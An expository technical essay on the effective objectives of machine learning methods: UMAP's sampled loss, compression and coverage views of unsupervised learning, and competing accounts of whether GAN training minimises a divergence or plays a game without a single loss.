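With UMAP, even the published formula turned out to be a poor guide to what the updates lower. UMAP is a program for drawing data with many dimensions as a flat map, and it is popular in biology. It gives each pair of data points a similarity μ between 0 and 1, which is zero unless one of the points is among the other's nearest neighbours. Each pair also has a similarity ν based on how close the two points are on the map. Leaving aside a constant factor, the published loss adds up

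−μ ln ν − (1 − μ) ln(1 − ν)

over all pairs, and it would be lowest if ν equalled μ for every pair. The first term pulls similar points together on the map, and the second pushes dissimilar points apart.

Computing every push would take too long on a large dataset, so UMAP samples them. Each time it pulls a pair together, it also pushes one of the two points away from a few random points, five by default. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the average effect. The weight on the push is

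(dᵢ + dⱼ)m/2n

instead of 1 − μ. Here n is the number of data points, m is the number of random points per pull, and dᵢ is the total similarity of point i to all the others, which is typically about 4 or 5. For a dataset of worm cells, the intended weight averaged 0.9999, while the largest effective weight was 0.0043.

As a result, UMAP treats nearly all neighbours as equally close, and the map loses most of the information in μ. If the push has weight r, the loss for a pair is lowest at ν = μ/(μ + r). With r = 0.004, the target is 0.98 for a pair with μ = 0.2 and 0.996 for a pair with μ = 0.9. When Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the similarities, so that the furthest of a cell's 30 neighbours counted as the closest, the map was at least as good. They also ran UMAP on a ring of 1,000 points that was already flat, starting from the original layout, and it squeezed the ring almost to a thin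 line. On the worm data, the published loss rose during much of the training while their effective loss fell.

Strictly speaking, UMAP doesn't have an effective objective. It pushes the chosen point away from each random point but leaves the random point where it is, and in general the average of such updates is not the gradient of any function. Damrich and Hamprecht changed the method to push the random point away too, which gave it a loss, and the maps looked much the same.

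Minimising UMAP's published formula exactly would not improve its maps. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that in practice doing so pushes points apart too strongly. Damrich and Hamprecht conjecture that UMAP makes good maps because its sampling, a shortcut its designers introduced to save time, happens to balance the pulls and pushes between points.

### What an unsupervised system will converge to

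In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an Arbital essay written when supervised learning dominated the field, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a system that learns to recognise which scenes contain humans. If it trains on human labels, he expects more capable versions to converge to the labels a human would give, including mistakes. People hope that an unsupervised system would instead learn which scenes really contain humans, even where a human labeller would go wrong. Christiano advises against relying on this, because it is "not clear exactly what the unsupervised approach would do". He thinks the problem is more serious for vaguer concepts such as "good".

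He groups prediction and density estimation (learning how probable each example is) with supervised learning, because in both cases one can say what better performance means. His distinction therefore doesn't exactly match the one between labelled and unlabelled data. On this view, we can reason about a language model's next-token predictions in the same way as about a classifier's labels, but we can't assume that the model contains a concept of "human" in a form we could use to give it instructions. The results on disentangled factors and on the circle of labels support him, since in both cases equally good models can organise the same information differently. His advice is about what researchers should count on, and he also says that progress in unsupervised learning should make people more optimistic about controlling AI.

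Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more hopeful account in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. In the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he describes the puzzle as "you optimize one objective but you care about another objective". In supervised learning, low test error is guaranteed if the training error is low, the model has fewer degrees of freedom than there are training examples, and the test data come from the same source as the training data. He wanted a comparable guarantee for unsupervised learning and proposed compression as the way to get one.

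Suppose X is a large unlabelled dataset and Y is the data for a task we care about. X takes up 100 megabytes and Y takes up 10 when compressed separately, but a good compressor can fit both into 104 by compressing them together. The 6 megabytes saved come from structure that X and Y share. A better compressor would find more of it, so learning X well helps with Y to the extent that the two are related. If X is pure noise, it won't help at all, but a user with a good enough compressor will at least know that nobody could have used X to do much better on Y.

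The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and an ideal compressor would replace the file with that program. Another compressor can beat this ideal by at most the length of its own decoder, because the decoder and the compressed file together form a program that outputs the original. No computer can find the shortest program for every file. Sutskever argues that gradient descent on a large neural network is a rough, practical version of the same search, since a network is a kind of small program. Compression is more closely connected to likelihood, because a token with probability q takes −log₂ q bits to encode. A token with a probability of 1/8, for example, takes three bits. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the compressed size of the data, not counting the bits needed to describe the model itself.

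As evidence, Sutskever cited iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI project that trained transformers, the architecture behind GPT, to predict images one pixel at a time. The better a model predicted pixels, the more accurately a linear classifier could recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 from the model's internal vectors. On ImageNet, iGPT nearly matched the best unsupervised methods of the time. Sutskever acknowledged that the theory doesn't explain why a linear classifier should be enough, and that GPT models' behaviour can make sense without it. A forum post, *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, mentions another weakness that an audience member raised. The order of the data affects how a network trains but makes no difference to Kolmogorov complexity.

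Sutskever and Christiano disagree less than it may seem. Sutskever explains why unlabelled data should help with a task once someone has supplied Y, through labels or examples. Christiano doubts that a system will find the concept we have in mind when nobody has supplied it. Compression doesn't remove that doubt, as the example of size and brightness shows. Both descriptions encode the pictures equally well, so only program length could favour one of them, and the shorter program need not use the factors that people would choose.

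*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a narrower answer to Sutskever's puzzle, for language models that will go through further training. It argues that cross-entropy can poorly predict a model's later performance, and proposes coverage instead, which is roughly how much probability the model gives to high-quality responses. If a method generates 100 answers and keeps the best, at least one will be good about 63% of the time when each answer has a 1% chance of being good, but only about 1% of the time when each has a 0.01% chance. The paper argues that next-token prediction implicitly pushes models towards good coverage, and that coverage carries over to new data faster than cross-entropy does.

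Wang reaches a related conclusion. Accurate prediction concentrates probability on plausible tokens, so later training has to choose among perhaps 20 candidates instead of 50,000. The corresponding term in his error bound falls from ln 50,000 (10.8) to ln 20 (3.0). Both results explain why a model trained only to predict text is a good starting point for an assistant. Whoever designs the later training decides which of the plausible answers count as good.

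## The view that a generative adversarial network minimises a distance between distributions

A GAN also learns from unlabelled data, but it has two written losses, and a step that lowers one usually raises the other, so it isn't obvious that the system minimises anything. "Generative Adversarial Nets", the paper that introduced GANs, proves that under ideal conditions the generator's updates lower a single quantity, which measures how far the distribution of its samples is from that of the real data. If this also holds in practice, a GAN has an effective objective much like that of a model trained by maximum likelihood.

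### The value function

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, define both losses with one formula. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z), and the discriminator's output D(x) is the probability that a picture x is real. The value function is

V(D, G) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E means an average, over real pictures in the first term and over random z in the second. Updates to the discriminator raise V, and updates to the generator lower it. For the discriminator, this is ordinary supervised learning. V is −2 times the cross-entropy of a classifier, like the spam filter, on equal numbers of real and generated pictures.

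Suppose the generator stays fixed. Let p(x) be the probability of x in the real data and q(x) its probability among the generator's samples. Each x contributes p ln D + q ln(1 − D) to V. The slope of this expression in D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Substituting this best discriminator into V gives

Σ p ln(p/(p + q)) + Σ q ln(q/(p + q)).

Now let m = (p + q)/2 be the average of the two distributions. Replacing p + q with 2m takes a ln 2 out of each sum and leaves

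−ln 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m).

Half the sum of these two KL divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It is zero when p and q are equal, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693. When the discriminator is perfect, V equals −ln 4 + 2 JSD, so a generator that lowers V also lowers the JSD.

For example, suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin, and the generator produces heads with probability 0.9. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 for heads and 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 for tails, and V is −1.183. If the generator's probability of heads falls to 0.8 and the discriminator adjusts, V falls to −1.285. V reaches its minimum, −ln 4 (about −1.386), when the generator produces heads with probability 0.5.

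### Choosing a GAN by choosing a distance

*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is one of many divergences that a GAN could minimise. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is Σ q f(p/q). Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives KL(p‖q), and f(u) = −ln u gives KL(q‖p). Nobody can compute these sums directly for pictures, because p and q are unknown. But a convex curve lies on or above all its tangent lines, so replacing f with a tangent line at each x gives an underestimate that can be calculated by averaging over samples. The discriminator's output sets the tangent line at each x. Training the discriminator raises the underestimate, which becomes exact if the discriminator is perfect.

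Nowozin and colleagues tested this by fitting a single bell curve to data from a mixture of several. No single bell curve can match such data, so the best fit depends on the divergence. By numerical integration, the best mean was 1.01 for KL(p‖q) and 1.58 for KL(q‖p). GANs trained on these divergences learned means of 1.03 and 1.56, even though the discriminator was updated only once for each generator update. For each of five divergences, the model trained on that divergence also scored best on it.

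This is good evidence for the view, but the generator had only two parameters. When the team trained large networks on photographs of classrooms, three different divergences gave equally realistic pictures. Their explanation is that the choice of divergence matters only if the generator is too limited to match the data. The pictures would also be equally realistic if the discriminators were too far from perfect to measure the three divergences.

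*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposes training the generator on a distance outside this family, the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to move the probability in one distribution until it matches the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Suppose the real data are points on a vertical line at horizontal position 0, and the generator produces points on a parallel line at position θ. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the generator's line approaches, whereas the JSD stays at ln 2 until the lines coincide.

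A theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality turns the Wasserstein distance into a game. The distance equals the largest possible value of

E[f(real x)] − E[f(generated x)]

over all functions f whose slope is never steeper than 1. In the example with θ positive, the function "minus the horizontal position" attains the value θ. A network called a critic replaces the discriminator and learns f. To limit its slope, Arjovsky and colleagues forced each of its weights to stay between −0.01 and 0.01.

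### What the proofs assume

The derivation assumes a perfect discriminator before every generator step, networks that can represent any function, and averages over the whole data distribution. In their convergence proof, Goodfellow and colleagues also update the distribution q directly, whereas training updates a network's parameters. In their experiments, they took one discriminator step per generator step. They note that training the discriminator fully each time would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow says only that learning in this game "resembles" minimising the JSD. Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020), in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, call the assumption of a perfect discriminator "essentially never true in practice".

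In the coin example, suppose the discriminator is fixed at 0.357 for heads and 0.833 for tails while the generator keeps lowering V. The generator lowers V most by producing only tails, because the discriminator rates tails as more likely to be real. V falls to −2.398, far below the supposed minimum of −1.386, but the JSD more than doubles, from 0.102 to 0.216, which means the generator's samples have moved further from the data. If the two networks keep reacting to each other in this way, they can cycle, which could not happen if training steadily reduced a distance.

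### When the distributions do not overlap

A perfect discriminator causes a different problem, which *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) traces to the shape of the two distributions. Nowozin and colleagues' generator for handwritten digits, for instance, turned 100 random numbers into 784 pixels, so its possible outputs lie on thin surfaces of at most 100 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. Real pictures probably lie on thin surfaces too. Two such surfaces will almost always miss each other or cross in a set of zero probability, as two lines on a page cross at a point. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the JSD is then exactly ln 2, however good the samples look. A perfect discriminator exists, and it gives the generator a gradient of zero.

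To check this, they trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes separated real from generated pictures perfectly in fewer than 50 iterations, and the generator's gradient shrank rapidly, in one case by five orders of magnitude. The generator therefore gets almost no gradient from an accurate discriminator, and the gradients it gets from an inaccurate one may not match those of the JSD.

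GANs learned to make good pictures, so something other than a falling JSD must account for much of their progress. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments with pictures of bedrooms, an ordinary GAN's samples improved while the estimated JSD stayed level or rose, often close to its maximum of about 0.69. The estimate is a lower bound, so the true JSD was at least as high.

### What a limited discriminator measures

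Real discriminators are finite, so they cannot detect every difference between distributions. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define the "neural net distance", which depends on how well a given class of networks can tell two distributions apart. They prove that with a moderate number of training examples, the distribution of a generator that wins the game is close to the true one in this distance, a guarantee that does not hold for the usual distances.

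The difference can be large. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of lecture notes on deep learning theory from Princeton, describes a generator that only reproduces images picked at random from a fixed set of real ones. If the set is large enough relative to the discriminator's capacity, no discriminator of that capacity can reliably distinguish it from the full variety of real images. The necessary size depends on the discriminator, so more training data doesn't help. A generator somewhat larger than the discriminator can store such a set. The training objective therefore can't rule out mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a small part of the variety in the data.

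A very large discriminator has the opposite fault, because it can distinguish samples that come from identical distributions. For example, a network with somewhat more than a million parameters can tell apart two separate samples of a million points from the same 100-dimensional normal distribution.

### The generator loss used in practice

Goodfellow and colleagues also recommend that the generator minimise −ln D(G(z)), now called the non-saturating loss, instead of ln(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the discriminator easily spots generated pictures, so D(G(z)) is close to zero and the original loss is nearly flat. If D(G(z)) is 0.01, the original loss has a slope of size 0.01 with respect to the discriminator's score (the number it feeds into the sigmoid), while the new loss has a slope of size 0.99.

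Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what this change does. With a perfect discriminator, the new gradient is the gradient of

KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD.

The coin example confirms this. When the probability of heads is 0.9, increasing it raises KL(q‖p) at a rate of 2.197 and 2 JSD at a rate of 1.350. The difference, 0.847, equals the slope of the new loss, −ln 0.357 + ln 0.833.

Arjovsky and Bottou regard the minus sign as an apparent fault because the subtracted term pushes the distributions apart. But the whole expression is still a divergence. Writing out the logarithms shows that it equals 2 KL(m‖p), which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A defender of the view can therefore accept the new loss and say that training minimises a different distance.

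The change affects which errors the loss penalises heavily. A generator that produces only heads has a KL(q‖p) of ln 2, while KL(p‖q), the quantity behind maximum likelihood, is infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest that this is why GANs produce convincing pictures but leave out parts of the data. The new loss doesn't solve the overlap problem either. When Arjovsky and Bottou trained the discriminator closer to perfection, the generator's gradients became large and erratic, and updates based on them made the samples worse.

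### Repairing the assumptions

One response is to make the distributions overlap. If designers add random noise to both real and generated pictures, each distribution spreads through the whole space, and a perfect discriminator then gives a useful gradient. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the Wasserstein distance between the original distributions is at most

2σ + 2C√J,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, J is the JSD between the noisy distributions, and C is the width of the region that contains them. Lowering J therefore lowers a ceiling on the distance that matters. According to *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021), Roth and colleagues found a penalty on the discriminator's gradients that approximates the effect of noise without adding any.

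The Wasserstein GAN doesn't need the distributions to overlap. Since its distance doesn't level off, designers can train the critic much closer to its optimum without losing the gradient, and Arjovsky and colleagues took about five critic steps for each generator step. In their experiments, the critic's estimate of the distance fell as the pictures improved, and they saw no mode collapse. This is the strongest support for the view on real images, but the estimate is rough. Its scale depends on the critic's architecture, and Arjovsky and colleagues say they can't tell how close it is to the true distance. They also call their limit on the critic's weights a "clearly terrible way" to control the critic's slope. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) points out that this limit allows only some of the functions that the theorem requires.

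Munk and colleagues try to bring the discriminator closer to its optimum by changing the generator's loss. They first prove that, for GANs in general and under mild conditions, a perfect discriminator gives the generator the correct gradient of the distance. They then add a penalty proportional to the squared size of the discriminator's own gradient, which is zero when the discriminator is perfect. In the coin example, if the discriminator's two outputs are its parameters, this squared size is 0 at the start and about 31 after the jump to all tails, so the penalty discourages the jump.

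They report that the penalty improved training on three image datasets, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images and is lower for better samples. But other researchers had already proposed the same penalty to help a two-player game converge, so the improvement doesn't favour one interpretation over the other. A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee that the discriminator is the best possible.

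Theorists still teach and extend the view, usually stating its conditions. *The Minimax Principle II* calls the generator's task against a perfect discriminator "mathematically equivalent" to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but describes the perfect discriminator as an unrealistic assumption. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise treats the ideal GAN objective separately from finite samples and neural distances.

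Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, derive a new GAN from the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve at telling real from generated samples. With no limits on the discriminator, their game minimises the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For the fair coin and the 0.9 coin, this distance is 0.4 and the lowest error rate is 0.3. Training without limits was unstable, so they restricted the discriminator's slope, as in a Wasserstein GAN. After 20 passes through the data, the restricted version had an FID of 44.2 on CIFAR-10, against 60.0 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. The restriction also changed the distance, although the formula for the loss stayed the same. On a bounded region, the new quantity is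 zero exactly when the Wasserstein distance is zero, and the two stay within a constant factor of each other. The distance that the loss measures therefore depends on the discriminators the designers allow.

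## The view that a GAN plays a game and minimises no single loss

The derivation of a distance assumes that the discriminator fully adapts to the generator before every generator step. In practice, both networks change together, so we can treat all their parameters as one list and use an exact test from calculus to check whether the joint updates go downhill on any function.

### The symmetry test

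Suppose a training method adjusts two parameters, x and y, by descending some smooth function φ(x, y). It moves x against the slope ∂φ/∂x and y against the slope ∂φ/∂y. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so the rate at which x's slope changes with y must equal the rate at which y's slope changes with x. With many parameters, this must hold for every pair, so the matrix of all these rates, the Jacobian, must be symmetric. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere and the space of parameter settings has no holes, the updates follow the gradient of some function.

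Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, illustrate the problem with a game that has one parameter per player. One player chooses x to minimise xy, and the other chooses y to maximise it, or equivalently to minimise −xy. The slope for x is y, and the slope for y is −x. When y rises by 1, x's slope rises by 1. When x rises by 1, y's slope falls by 1. The Jacobian is therefore

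( 0  1 )
( −1  0 ),

which is antisymmetric, meaning that each entry is minus its mirror image. No function has these slopes.

The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, where neither player can lower its own loss by moving alone. With infinitely small steps, the players circle this point forever at a constant distance. Each lap returns x and y to their starting values, so no function of x and y can keep decreasing throughout the lap.

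With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. From (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so after 100 steps the distance from the equilibrium has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. If y responds to x's new value instead of its old one, the path stays close to the original circle but doesn't approach the equilibrium.

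In the original GAN, the generator lowers V and the discriminator raises it. Each Jacobian entry that links a generator parameter to a discriminator parameter is therefore the negative of the entry mirrored across the diagonal. The matrix could be symmetric only if all these entries were zero, in which case changing the discriminator would never change the generator's gradient. A GAN works only because the discriminator does affect that gradient, so its joint updates fail the symmetry test. With the non-saturating loss, the two networks' losses are no longer exact opposites, but the mirrored entries still differ in general.

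Two players with opposed losses can still jointly descend a single function. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, one player chooses x to minimise x² + y² while the other chooses y to maximise it. Each player's slope depends only on its own parameter, so their joint updates descend x² − y². This function has no minimum, and y grows without bound.

### Descent and rotation

Many games lie between pure descent and pure circling. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) splits the Jacobian J into a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J reflected across its diagonal. If A is zero everywhere, simultaneous gradient descent is ordinary descent on one function, and the game is a "potential game". If S is zero everywhere, the updates move at right angles to the gradient of ½‖ξ‖², where ξ is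 the list of all the players' slopes, so ½‖ξ‖² stays constant, as energy does in a frictionless orbit. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a "Hamiltonian game". In the xy game, the constant quantity is ½(x² + y²).

The xy game becomes a mixture if each player's loss also includes a small penalty on the size of its own parameter, (c/2)x² for one and (c/2)y² for the other. The symmetric part of the Jacobian then has c along its diagonal, and the antisymmetric part doesn't change. With infinitely small steps, the players spiral in to the equilibrium, and x² + y² keeps falling as they do. So a game can fail the symmetry test and still have a quantity that falls steadily, although the updates don't follow its steepest descent.

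Real steps also spiral in, but only if they are small enough. A step of size h multiplies x² + y² by (1 − hc)² + h². If c is 0.04, steps of 0.05 shrink it slightly, but steps of 0.1 make it grow. The limit is 2c/(1 + c²), or about 0.08 here, so the weaker the descending part, the smaller the steps have to be. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) derived the general form of this limit and then examined a small GAN trained on eight clusters of points around a circle. Near the equilibrium, the Jacobian indicated rotation with almost no descent. Ordinary simultaneous training jumped from cluster to cluster for 20,000 steps without settling.

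Balduzzi and colleagues use their split to correct the updates. Their method, symplectic gradient adjustment, multiplies the slopes by Aᵀ and adds the result to the original slopes. In the xy game, this adds a pull straight towards the equilibrium. When Letcher and colleagues trained a GAN on 16 clusters in a plane, simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while the adjusted version converged quickly. On a single round cloud of points in 75 dimensions, an ordinary GAN captured the spread in only one direction, and the adjusted one captured roughly all of it. The correction changes how the two players' steps interact, whereas the distance view would recommend training the discriminator to optimality.

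The lack of a common loss also makes training hard to monitor. Letcher and colleagues point out that neither network's loss is a useful guide to picture quality. An engineer training a spam filter can track progress by watching one loss fall, but a GAN's losses can stay level while its pictures improve.

### Learning where the distance gives no direction

The symmetry test concerns both networks together, so a defender of the distance view can reply that only the generator matters, and that its updates might still lower a distance. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca, Goodfellow (the lead author of the original GAN paper) and colleagues looked for cases where that account predicts failure.

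Fedus and colleagues turned Arjovsky and colleagues' example of two parallel lines into an experiment. The real data lay on a line in a higher-dimensional space, and the generator could produce points on another line. Until the lines meet, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at ln 2 and gives the generator no gradient to follow. Yet when Fedus and colleagues trained a GAN with the non-saturating loss for 200,000 steps, with five discriminator updates per step, the generator's line moved onto the data. They also compared several kinds of GAN over 1,000 runs per setting. The plain non-saturating GAN was the most sensitive to its settings, and its fit got worse as they added dimensions.

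Part of the explanation is that the non-saturating loss stays steep when the discriminator easily spots generated samples. If the real and generated data are two bell curves of width 1 with centres 10 apart, and the discriminator is perfect, the slope at the centre of the generated curve is about 10 for the non-saturating loss and about 10 × e^−50 for the original loss. This example is not much of a problem for the distance view, because the non-saturating loss has its own distance, 2 KL(m‖p), which also has a useful slope here.

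The parallel lines are a better counterexample. Half of m's probability lies on the generator's line, where the real data have none, so KL(m‖p) is infinite until the lines coincide. Neither textbook distance could have guided the generator. The discriminator's output probably did, because a small network can't jump abruptly from "real" to "fake", so its output slopes from one line towards the other. A defender could call this a distance measured by limited discriminators, but that distance depends on the network and on how far its training has got, and the loss formula specifies neither.

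When Fedus and colleagues raised the number of discriminator updates per step to 100, the non-saturating GAN fitted the data worse than with 1, 5 or 10. This agrees with Arjovsky and Bottou's warning about discriminators that are too good. The GAN therefore did best when it was further from the condition under which, in theory, it minimises a distance.

The team then tested the gradient penalty that other researchers had designed for Wasserstein GANs, where the theory requires a critic with limited slope. They added it to non-saturating GANs, where that theory gives no reason to expect it to help. It made training more reliable on the synthetic data and on three image datasets, where they tried 27 settings of each model. A second penalty, from a different theory, helped about as much, so the benefit doesn't depend on the Wasserstein distance. But the penalty also restricts the discriminator,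 which changes the distance it can measure, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of a more stable game.

### What the generator's loss measures

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, makes a simpler argument. The generator's step lowers the average of some function of D(G(z)) with the discriminator held fixed. When the real and generated distributions match, a divergence between them is at its lowest and the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. But the usual generator losses keep falling as D(G(z)) rises past one half towards 1, so the generator overshoots, as in the coin example where it switches to producing only tails. A true divergence can never be negative, yet Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the estimated divergence went negative after generator steps and became positive again after discriminator steps.

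She built a range of other generator losses, some of which are true divergences if the discriminator is optimal, and trained a GAN once with each for 25 passes through CIFAR-10. With the standard discriminator, 29 of her 30 alternatives gave an FID between 56 and 67, and the other failed. The non-saturating loss gave 57.7. The original loss, which the theory links most directly to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, gave 90.5.

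On a small synthetic dataset of points along a spiral in the plane, several of the true divergences did much worse, leaving a typical gap of 1.4 to 1.6 between generated and real points, compared with 0.06 for the non-saturating loss. She suspects that aiming for an output of one half pushes the generator too weakly to keep up with the discriminator.

The image results come from single short runs, so small differences between the scores mean little, but the similarity across so many formulas is harder to explain if each GAN is minimising its own distance. The argument about overshooting is weaker when the generator's steps are very small, because a small step uses only the gradient, and Munk and colleagues proved that a perfect discriminator gives the generator the right one. As a similar compromise, Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that a GAN that trains its discriminator for many steps could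 be descending a distance, overshooting, and then re-estimating the distance before it continues. She notes that this covers only GANs trained that way, and that a leading face generator of the time used one discriminator update per step.

### Training both networks at once as the source of success

Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) argue in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* that GANs make good pictures because the generator and discriminator are trained simultaneously. They begin with a dilemma for the view that distances explain it. Without restrictions, a discriminator can pick out the individual training pictures and separate them perfectly from any generator's samples, so the distance is always at its maximum. Restricting the discriminator's slope avoids this, but requires a choice about which pictures count as close together. The usual restrictions compare pictures pixel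 by pixel, although warping a picture by an amount people hardly notice can change many of its pixels. They also cite an earlier method that approximated the Wasserstein distance better than a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty did, but made worse-looking pictures.

Their own account starts from another small game. One player chooses x to minimise x² + 10xy + y², and the other chooses y to maximise it. If x stays fixed, y grows without limit, because y² does. But if both players move at once, with steps of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, they converge to (0, 0), because y's growth pushes x the other way, which turns y back before it gets far. This point isn't an equilibrium, because with x at 0, y = 0 is the second player's worst nearby choice. Convergence also depends on the step sizes. If both players use steps of 0.01, they spiral outwards.

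Schäfer and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a GAN trained on handwritten digits. Once the GAN was making good pictures, they froze the generator and kept training the discriminator, whose loss quickly dropped to near zero. When they instead kept training both networks from the same point, the losses stayed fairly stable and the discriminator changed much more slowly. The good pictures had therefore come from a state that only joint training maintained, and even joint training would eventually have moved the networks out of it.

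This doesn't explain why such states should have good generators. To explain that, the team hypothesise that discriminators learn to detect visible flaws sooner than invisible ones. The generator would then get corrections for the flaws people notice before the discriminator could learn to exploit the rest. As evidence, they removed the gradient penalty from an existing Wasserstein GAN and trained it on CIFAR-10 with competitive gradient descent, in which each player's step takes the other's likely response into account. Its Inception score, a measure of how recognisable and varied the pictures are, was the highest in their experiments. This favours an explanation based on the players' interaction, because removing the penalty also removed the link to the Wasserstein distance.

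Training in finite steps adds a further interaction between the two networks. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* extends the earlier correction for step length to two-player games and finds an extra term in the update of a GAN's discriminator. The term's strength depends on how confident the discriminator is about the generator's samples, though the effect may be small.

### GANs that have no equilibrium

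Calling training a game suggests that it ends at an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested this by training three standard GANs on each of two datasets, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more steps. If training had reached an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss further. In all six cases, the loss dropped quickly and the generated images became much worse.

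This rules out an equilibrium, but not the distance view. A frozen discriminator soon goes out of date, and lowering a loss based on it needn't lower any distance. On either view, the pictures should therefore get worse.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also prove that some GANs have no equilibrium. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve of width 2 centred at 0, while the generator can place a bell curve anywhere but can't make it wider than 1. If the generator's curve is also centred at 0, the best possible discriminator gives a probability of 0.33 that a point at 0 is real and 0.94 for a point at 3, because the generator rarely produces points that far out. The generator can then lower its loss by moving its curve outwards. Once the discriminator adapts, the generator can lower its loss by moving again. A Wasserstein GAN can have an equilibrium when the generator's curve is too wide for the data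 instead of too narrow, so limits on the generator don't always rule one out.

An equilibrium exists if the generator can match the data exactly. But with a finite training set, an exact match means reproducing the training pictures, which designers usually want to prevent.

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker condition, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may adjust within a limited range before we check whether the generator could do better. According to *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021), this is the ordinary equilibrium if the discriminator cannot adjust at all, and a Stackelberg equilibrium if it can adjust without limit. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the generator moves first and the discriminator gives its best reply. A generator that does as well as possible against that reply minimises the distance to the data, so the distance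 view describes the Stackelberg end of the range. For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the generator closest to the data gives a proximal equilibrium, even where no ordinary one exists.

### Regularised games that converge

Mescheder and colleagues wrote that GANs are "best understood in the context of divergence minimization", yet they studied training as a game. The two positions are compatible if the goal of training is to minimise a divergence and the game is the method used to reach it. On this reading, the cycling and instability are faults in the training method, and a better method should remove them.

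Mescheder and colleagues addressed this by penalising both players for the squared size of all the slopes, which pulls them towards points where neither is moving. They proved that the penalty makes zero-sum games converge if training starts close enough to an equilibrium, and with it their GAN learned all eight clusters. Letcher and colleagues object that the penalty isn't safe for games in general, because it can make training settle at the highest point of an ordinary loss.

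Later work penalises the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to the picture. When the generator already matches the data, any remaining slope pushes it away again, so the discriminator should be flat there. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) adds two such penalties, one on real pictures and one on generated ones, to a loss based on *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018). In that loss, the discriminator scores how much more real a real picture looks than a generated one. Under the ordinary loss, the generator can move all its samples just past a single boundary between real and fake. Comparing pairs puts a boundary near each real picture, which makes the generator less likely to leave out part of the data.

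They prove that this loss doesn't always converge without penalties, and that either penalty is enough for convergence from a nearby start with small steps. They then trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common types of picture:

| Loss | Penalty on real pictures only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | diverged | 693 types |
| Paired comparison | diverged | all 1,000 types |

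The theorem covers the paired loss with one penalty, but training still diverged, and changing the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. Huang and colleagues explain that training starts far from the equilibrium, where a penalty on real pictures has little effect on the discriminator's behaviour on generated ones.

With both penalties, the researchers could drop the tricks earlier GANs relied on and use more modern networks. Their model reached an FID of 2.75 on a standard set of faces, better than the 3.78 of StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN. On small ImageNet pictures it scored 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in stages. EDM ran its network 79 times per picture, while the GAN ran its network once. The researchers had not tested their model on large ImageNet pictures or on generating pictures from text.

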